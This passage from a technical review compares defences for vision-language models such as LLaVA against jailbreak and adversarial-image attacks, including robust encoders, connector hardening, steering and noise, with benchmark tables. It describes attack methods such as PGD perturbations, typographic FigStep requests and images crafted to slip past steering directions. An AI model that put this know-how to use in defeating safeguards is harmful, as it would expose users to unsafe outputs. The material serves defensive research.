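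SEA's success suggests that a lack of training in refusing images matters at least as much as the distance between image and text representations. It doesn't fully rule out the connector as a cause, because training updated all the model's weights. Fine-tuning lowered the image model's MME score by a quarter, but text-only fine-tuning lowered it nearly as much, so the synthetic vectors are not the main reason. With DPO, the score fell by less than 2 percent.

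### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Access needed | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGap | Both stages of training | Usual captioned images; no harmful examples | About 5% more training time; nothing extra in use |
| TGA | Both stages of training | A caption and a retrieved text for each of 1.2 million images | Training on 64 V100 chips; a text search for each image in use |
| CMRM | Internal vectors while the model runs | Sample requests, with and without a blank image | Answers take 1 to 26% longer |
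| VLM-Guard | Internal vectors while the model runs | 64 pairs of harmful and harmless questions | One set of directions to store and apply at selected layers |
| SEA | Weights, for fine-tuning | About 3,000 text examples | Up to 24 seconds per synthetic image on one consumer chip, then fine-tuning; nothing extra in use |

A developer who is already training a model can add ReGap with little extra work, but results from LLaVA suggest it needs to be combined with another defence. For a finished model with accessible weights, SEA with DPO looks like the better choice, especially for harmful content that appears only in the image. Making 3,000 synthetic images would take about 20 hours on one chip. CMRM and VLM-Guard suit developers who can't retrain, but they need calibration for each model. A company's customers usually can't use any of these methods because they don't have access to the model's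 weights or internal vectors.

The test that Zhang and colleagues used would reveal over-refusal, because it combines harmful requests with harmless ones that sound risky. Developers can run it with and without an image, before and after the repair. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) attributes some over-refusal to the image's contribution to a vector, which can point towards refusal even when the picture is safe. Its remedy measures that contribution with randomly coloured images and subtracts it before steering.

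If image representations lost detail, the model would first get worse at tasks such as reading small text, counting, and locating objects, while its general descriptions stayed good. When a safety test presents requests as text in images, developers can also ask the model to transcribe that text. Fewer unsafe answers indicate better safety only for images the model can still read.

### Failures that a closer match leaves in place

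Even if image representations matched text perfectly, the multimodal model would still reproduce the language model's own mistakes, as Chen and colleagues' theorem implies for speech. For example, the language model behind LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 26.1 percent of the HADES requests even without pictures.

Most of these tests use fixed prompts and pictures, so they measure how a model handles known attacks, not how it handles an attacker who can optimise the picture. ReGap lowered the unsafe rate on adversarial pictures from 59.1 to 48.0 percent, but Yang and colleagues don't state whether they recomputed the pictures against the repaired model. If they reused pictures made for the original model, the rate may have fallen only because the perturbations weren't optimised for the repaired one. According to the audit of steering methods, which also assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt, someone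 who knew the direction could design an image whose shift mostly avoids it.

Correcting only the text representations can leave a model vulnerable to optimised images. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a defence that corrects text and image representations separately. When the researchers switched off only the image correction in Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate of optimised images rose from 4.60 to 46.13 percent.

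## Making the model resist altered images

Making the vision encoder robust protects LLaVA from small image perturbations far more than training the connector and language model to cope with them. Such training made LLaVA worse when the encoder was ordinary CLIP, and helped only a little when the encoder was already robust. These results are evidence against the connector being the main cause of the vulnerability, but there seems to be no good test of making the connector alone more robust.

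### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network resist perturbations. It has two nested steps:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,p,\,y)\Big]$$

For a training image $x$ with instruction $p$ and correct answer $y$, the inner step searches for the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the model's error $\mathcal{L}$. The outer step then changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on that attacked image. The search has to start again for each batch, because a perturbation that increased the error under the old weights may not do so under the new ones.

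$\theta$ can be a subset of the model's weights. Researchers can update only the encoder, only the connector or only the language model, and see which choice makes attacks fail.

The fullest study of this kind is *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, by Malik, Naseer and Khan. They began by changing only the encoder. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder in the usual two stages, without any attacked images. They then tested each model on 500 images from each of two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets.

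They used two end-to-end attacks. The single attack runs an automated version of projected gradient descent for 100 steps, using one correct caption or answer. The ensemble attack repeats this with several correct answers, drops the images the model has already failed on, and attacks the rest again with higher numerical precision. The table gives average scores at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

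| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, single | Captions, ensemble | Questions, clean | Questions, single | Questions, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
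| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |

FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP briefly fine-tuned on attacked photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. ViT-B/16 was trained to classify attacked ImageNet photographs, without captions. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained from the start to match attacked web images with their captions. AdvXL-G had similar pretraining, followed by training on ImageNet.

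AdvXLCLIP-L has the same size and architecture as the ordinary CLIP encoder, and the connector was a two-layer MLP in every model. Changing the encoder raised the caption score under the ensemble attack from 1.1 to 41.6, so a model with an MLP connector can be fairly robust. AdvXLCLIP-L also beat CLIP and FARE in OpenFlamingo, which uses cross-attention. But even with AdvXLCLIP-L, the attack cut the caption score by more than half, and the table can't show which part caused the remaining loss.

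The single attack made some models look much more robust than they were. With ordinary CLIP, LLaVA scored 6.2 on TextVQA, the reading test, at 4/255 and 6.5 at 8/255. A score that rises when the perturbation limit is larger suggests a weak attack, and the ensemble attack reduced LLaVA's score to zero.

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial training on images paired with text is the critical factor, and that scale alone is not enough. But their comparison doesn't separate the effect of captions from the effect of scale, because the only encoder that never learned from captions, ViT-B/16, was also smaller and trained on far less data. Testing a large encoder adversarially trained on web images without captions would show whether the captions are necessary. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also argues that earlier methods for making CLIP robust overlooked the role of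 language.

### Do the attacks follow the encoder?

Malik and colleagues tested whether images computed to attack one version of LLaVA also work on others, as they should if the attacks exploit a fault that all LLaVA connectors share. The versions had the same connector design and started from the same language model. Images attacked at 8/255 through ordinary CLIP cut that version's score on COCO captions to 2.0. The same images left the version with FARE at 114.1, compared with 117.9 on clean images, and the version with AdvXL-G at 109.8, compared with 110.4.

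The test supports the encoder as the explanation, but a robust encoder would weaken almost any small perturbation, including one aimed at a later part of the model. Swapping attacks between two ordinary encoders would be more decisive. Attacks did transfer in the opposite direction, from FARE to the CLIP it came from, lowering the CLIP version's score from 126.5 to 44.9.

Adding a robust encoder helps little if the weak one stays. In a LLaVA with both AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP, the single attack at 8/255 cut the COCO score to 10.9. Under the same attack, the score was 75.6 with AdvXL-G alone and 8.4 with CLIP alone. The model had evidently not learned to rely on the more robust encoder when the two disagreed, an ability that robust fusion is meant to add.

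### The cost of staying close to CLIP

Developers often want to harden an encoder without retraining the rest of LLaVA. The new encoder then has to produce features that the existing connector can read. FARE trains the encoder $\phi$ to keep its features for attacked images close to those that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives for clean ones:

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

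The inner step is the kind of feature-distance attack that Zhang and colleagues used to compare encoders with connectors. The method needs no captions or labels.

Copying the original encoder's features limits how robust a new encoder can become. For one-pixel images, the original encoder might give a feature of 0 at brightness 10 and 6 at brightness 14. An attacker who can change the brightness by 2 can turn both images into one with brightness 12, and the new encoder must give that image a single feature. The best compromise is 3, which is wrong by 3 in both cases. In general, if an attacker can turn two images into the same one, and their original features are a distance $D$ apart, the new encoder must be wrong by at least $D/2$ for one of them.

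An encoder that is free to rearrange its features could give an image and its altered version the same feature values, so the attacker would gain nothing from the alteration. The encoder could then no longer distinguish the two images, which may or may not matter. A new connector would also have to learn to interpret the rearranged features.

Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's low scores to the constraint that keeps it close to CLIP. That is plausible, but FARE also had far less adversarial training than AdvXLCLIP-L, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the constraint.

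Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, kept the brief training on ImageNet but changed the objective. They attached CLIP to a small language model with 450 million parameters and had the combined model describe each image before and after an attack. They then updated only the encoder, using a form of direct preference optimisation:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x')}\right)$$

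Here $y_w$ is the description of the clean image $x$, and $y_l$ is the description of the attacked image $x'$. The model being trained assigns them probabilities $\pi$, and the original model assigns them probabilities $\pi_0$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training responds to a difference. The loss falls as $y_w$ becomes more likely and $y_l$ less likely. It doesn't directly reward a correct description of the attacked image, so Liu and colleagues added a second term that does.

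They then moved the encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table compares their results with those of Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), who trained a larger encoder from scratch on attacked web images and captions in *Double Visual Defense*. Attacked scores are for an attack strength of 4/255.

| Encoder | Source | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | VQA v2, clean | VQA v2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
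| Ordinary CLIP | Liu and colleagues | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | Liu and colleagues | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| AdPO, trained at 2/255 | Liu and colleagues | 115.3 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 37.6 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 106.8 | 52.8 | 66.4 | 30.5 |
| ΔCLIP, trained on web data | Wang and colleagues | 120.1 | 100.1 | 74.8 | 59.6 |

AdPO clearly beats FARE when both train on perturbations of 2/255, and it barely lowers performance on clean images. Compared with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, AdPO scores higher on attacked questions but lower on attacked captions. The two groups attacked different samples of 500 images, so small differences mean little. Malik and colleagues also compared AdPO with FARE trained at 4/255 and found both similarly limited under the ensemble attack.

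The web-trained encoder, ΔCLIP, performs far better than both, though its size may explain part of the difference. Training it took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

### Training the rest of the model

If the connector or the language model were the main weakness, training them on attacked images should help even with an ordinary encoder. Malik and colleagues tested this by adding adversarial training to LLaVA's second training stage, which updates the connector and the language model, while keeping the encoder frozen. They attacked each training image with three steps of projected gradient descent at 4/255. The table gives average scores, and the attacked scores are from the ensemble attack at 8/255.

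| Encoder | Adversarial training of the rest | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary CLIP | Stage 2 | 54.8 | Under 1 | 36.6 | Under 1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | None | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Stage 2 | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Stages 1 and 2 | 89.3 | 42.0 | 48.8 | 30.7 |

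With ordinary CLIP, the training nearly halved the clean caption score and gave no protection. Under the weaker single attack at 4/255, it lowered scores from 9.6 to 3.3 for captions and from 14.0 to 8.4 for questions. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised scores under attack by 1.9 points for captions and 4.3 for questions. The training may have lowered the clean caption score more than the table shows, because the paper's scores for the two captioning datasets average 88.8 after stage 2 training, not the 92.1 it reports.

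A simple example shows why the encoder could make such a difference. Suppose it outputs 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attack can shift this number by up to 3. A value of 0.5 could then come from an attacked cat or an attacked dog, and no later part of the model could distinguish the two. The clean values of 1 and −1 are ambiguous in the same way, so training on these attacks would also make the model less confident about clean pictures.

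Now suppose a robust encoder limits the shift to 0.5. Attacked cats then lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and attacked dogs between −1.5 and −0.5. If the model answers "cat" only above 0.8, it gets some attacked cats wrong, but training can correct this by moving the threshold to 0.

The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The training might have failed for another reason, such as an unsuitable learning rate, even if the features held enough information. A one-off failure is less likely because Wang and colleagues independently report that adversarial instruction tuning of a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP produced "a completely crashed model", although they give no scores for it. With their robust encoder, the same kind of training at 8/255 raised VQA v2 accuracy under attack at that budget from 41.1 to 52.4 percent, but lowered clean accuracy from 74.8 to 69.5 percent.

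Adding adversarial training to stage 1, when only the connector is trained, made almost no difference. Captions for attacked images got slightly worse, and answers to questions about attacked images got slightly better. This is weak evidence about the connector, because the connector goes through adversarial training in stage 2 either way. The comparison shows only that starting earlier adds little benefit.

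Updating the robust encoder during stage 2 lowered the caption score on attacked images from 43.5 to 35.1, although clean scores were slightly higher. The short round of training may have undone some of what the encoder had learned from far more attacked images. Wang and colleagues also updated their encoder, at one-twentieth of the usual learning rate, and still gained robustness. They didn't compare this with a frozen encoder, so freezing it might have worked better.

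### Hardening the connector alone

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, come closest to a direct test. They search for image perturbations that most change the connector's output, then train the connector $C$ to reduce that change:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|C(\phi(x+\delta))-C(\phi(x))\|_2^2$$

They compared this method with FARE, which they call Robust CLIP, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They tested both on FigStep's written requests and on pictures related to a harmful request.

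| Model | Attack success, FigStep | Attack success, related pictures | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 36% | 32% | 55% |
| With hardened encoder | 34% | 25% | 50% |
| With hardened connector | 4% | 16% | 53% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that hardening the connector is more effective than hardening the encoder. However, both methods train against small pixel perturbations, and neither test uses them. FARE is meant to make the encoder recognise an attacked picture correctly, so there is no reason to expect it to stop LLaVA from reading and following a harmful request written in large letters.

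A connector could also reach a training loss of exactly zero by giving the same output for every image, which would pass on nothing about the picture. The ordinary accuracy of 53 percent makes a complete collapse of this kind unlikely, but the connector could still have lost fine detail. Without a reading test, it is unclear whether the 4 percent on FigStep reflects better safety or poor reading.

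It is also unclear whether the last row describes a model in which only the connector changed. The same two success rates appear elsewhere in the paper beside the full method's accuracy of 57.7 percent. The full method also trains the language model to refuse harmful requests under image and text attacks. It cut the success rates of three adaptive attacks from 68–100 percent to 2–8 percent, but this doesn't show what the connector contributed.

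An ablation on Bunny, a smaller model, suggests that adversarial training of the connector helps only modestly. Attacks succeeded 9 percent of the time on average without it, compared with 7 percent for the researchers' preferred configuration.

A proper test would freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector on attacked images. The training loss should measure the error in the model's answer, so that a connector with constant output would not score well. Researchers would then compute new end-to-end attacks against the trained model. They should also repeat the experiment with the same number of trainable weights in the encoder instead. Training the connector could help if attacks mostly shift features in directions that the answer doesn't need, because the connector could learn to discard those directions. It couldn't help where the encoder produces the same features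 for attacked images of cats and dogs.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) offers indirect evidence from CLIP, which has no connector to a language model. Training CLIP's text encoder as well as its vision encoder on attacked images made the results significantly worse. The researchers take this as a sign that the vision encoder is the central component to harden.

### Adding noise to the picture

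Developers who can't retrain a model can add random noise to each image before the model processes it. When Malik and colleagues did this with a LLaVA model that uses ordinary CLIP, its scores on attacked images rose from near zero to about the level of robust models, and its scores on clean images barely changed.

Noise disrupts the precise pattern of pixel changes that an attack depends on. The average cosine similarity between the visual tokens of each clean image and those of its attacked version was 0.53 without noise and rose to 0.71 as more noise was added. In the adversarially trained model, it was about 0.95 with or without noise, so there was little damage for noise to undo.

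They take the success of noise as evidence that the weakness lies mainly in the encoder. But they measured similarity only at the connector's output, so the 0.53 figure can't show how much the connector added.

Noise also helped against an attacker who expected it and averaged the attack over several noisy copies of the picture. But Malik and colleagues state that it does not protect against a fully informed attacker who adapts to the defence. They recommend noise only where the attacker doesn't know how the picture is processed before it reaches the model.

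Changing the prompt helps even less. Malik and colleagues tried telling the model that the image might be altered or that it was altered, and placing random characters or sentences before the question. Under the ensemble attack, these changes helped a LLaVA model with ordinary CLIP only marginally.

### Ordinary image damage

Blur, compression and sensor noise also change the encoder's features, but no one chooses them to make the model fail. A repair for such damage may therefore do nothing against an attack. In *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters* (ICML 2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues addressed ordinary damage by placing small trainable modules inside each block of a frozen vision encoder. They kept the connector frozen too.

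They first trained on 75,000 pairs of clean and damaged images, solely to make the features of each pair more similar. The features did become more similar, but the model's answers got worse. Liao and colleagues found the same mismatch with image classifiers. A corrected feature can be close to the right one and still be unlike anything the language model has learned to interpret. For example, if clean features are always 0 or 10, moving a damaged feature from 13 to 9 brings it closer to 10, but 9 still never occurs in clean images.

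The researchers therefore added a second network that learns to distinguish corrected features from clean ones, and trained the modules to make the two harder to tell apart. "Adversarial" in the paper's title refers to this training method, not to attacked images. The score on damaged images from R-Bench, a robustness test, rose from 58.79 to 59.39. A version whose modules contained only an MLP scored 59.19, but that MLP is inside the encoder and is separate from LLaVA's MLP connector.

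A 0.6-point improvement is very small, and showing that it is reliable would take repeated training runs. The modules add only 17 milliseconds per image, whereas restoring the picture first made the whole process about five times slower and didn't improve the answers.

### Choosing a defence

The best choice depends on how much of the model a developer can change. The performance losses for FARE and the first two rows are averages from Malik and colleagues' tests, and those for AdPO come from its developers.

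| What the developer can change | Defence to try first | Cost on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, connector and language model | An encoder pretrained on attacked images and captions, then LLaVA's usual training | 4 points on captions, 3 on questions |
| The same, with more computing power | Add adversarial training in stage 2 and keep the encoder frozen | A further 4 to 7 points on captions, 2 on questions |
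| Encoder only | AdPO, or FARE trained at the expected budget | AdPO: under 2 points on each test; FARE: 13 on captions, 6 on questions |
| Input picture only | Random noise | Small, but no protection from a fully informed attacker |

Robust encoders such as AdvXLCLIP-L are publicly available, so a developer doesn't have to do the pretraining. Malik and colleagues also suggest a low-compute way to choose between them before training a full LLaVA model. The developer fits a single matrix that converts the robust encoder's features into CLIP's, then tests whether the converted features still classify attacked images correctly. The encoders that did well on this test also did well in LLaVA.

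The perturbation size used in training should match the attacks the developer expects. In Wang and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning at 8/255 gave higher VQA v2 accuracy than tuning at 4/255 under attacks at 8/255 (52.4 versus 43.9 percent), but lower accuracy under attacks at 4/255 (61.0 versus 64.9 percent) and on clean images (69.5 versus 73.8 percent).

After any of these changes, testers need to run new adaptive attacks on the finished model, using several correct answers as targets and adding an attack on the encoder's features.

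Average clean scores can hide a serious loss in a model's ability to read text in images. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the clean TextVQA score was 42.9 with ordinary CLIP, 39.0 with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0 with FARE and 22.6 with AdvXL-G. Hardening may also make models more likely to identify objects that aren't in the picture. On POPE, the F1 score fell from 86.4 with ordinary CLIP to 77.1 with FARE, but only to 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L.

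Tests of targeted attacks count any reply other than the attacker's chosen sentence as a success for the defence, so they also need to check the quality of the replies. Wang and colleagues found that targeted attacks at 8/255 succeeded 1.7 percent of the time against both the FARE model and a model with their web-trained encoder. Under attack, the FARE model's captions scored 57.9 and the other model's scored 103.5, so the FARE model almost always avoided the attacker's sentence but often described the picture badly.
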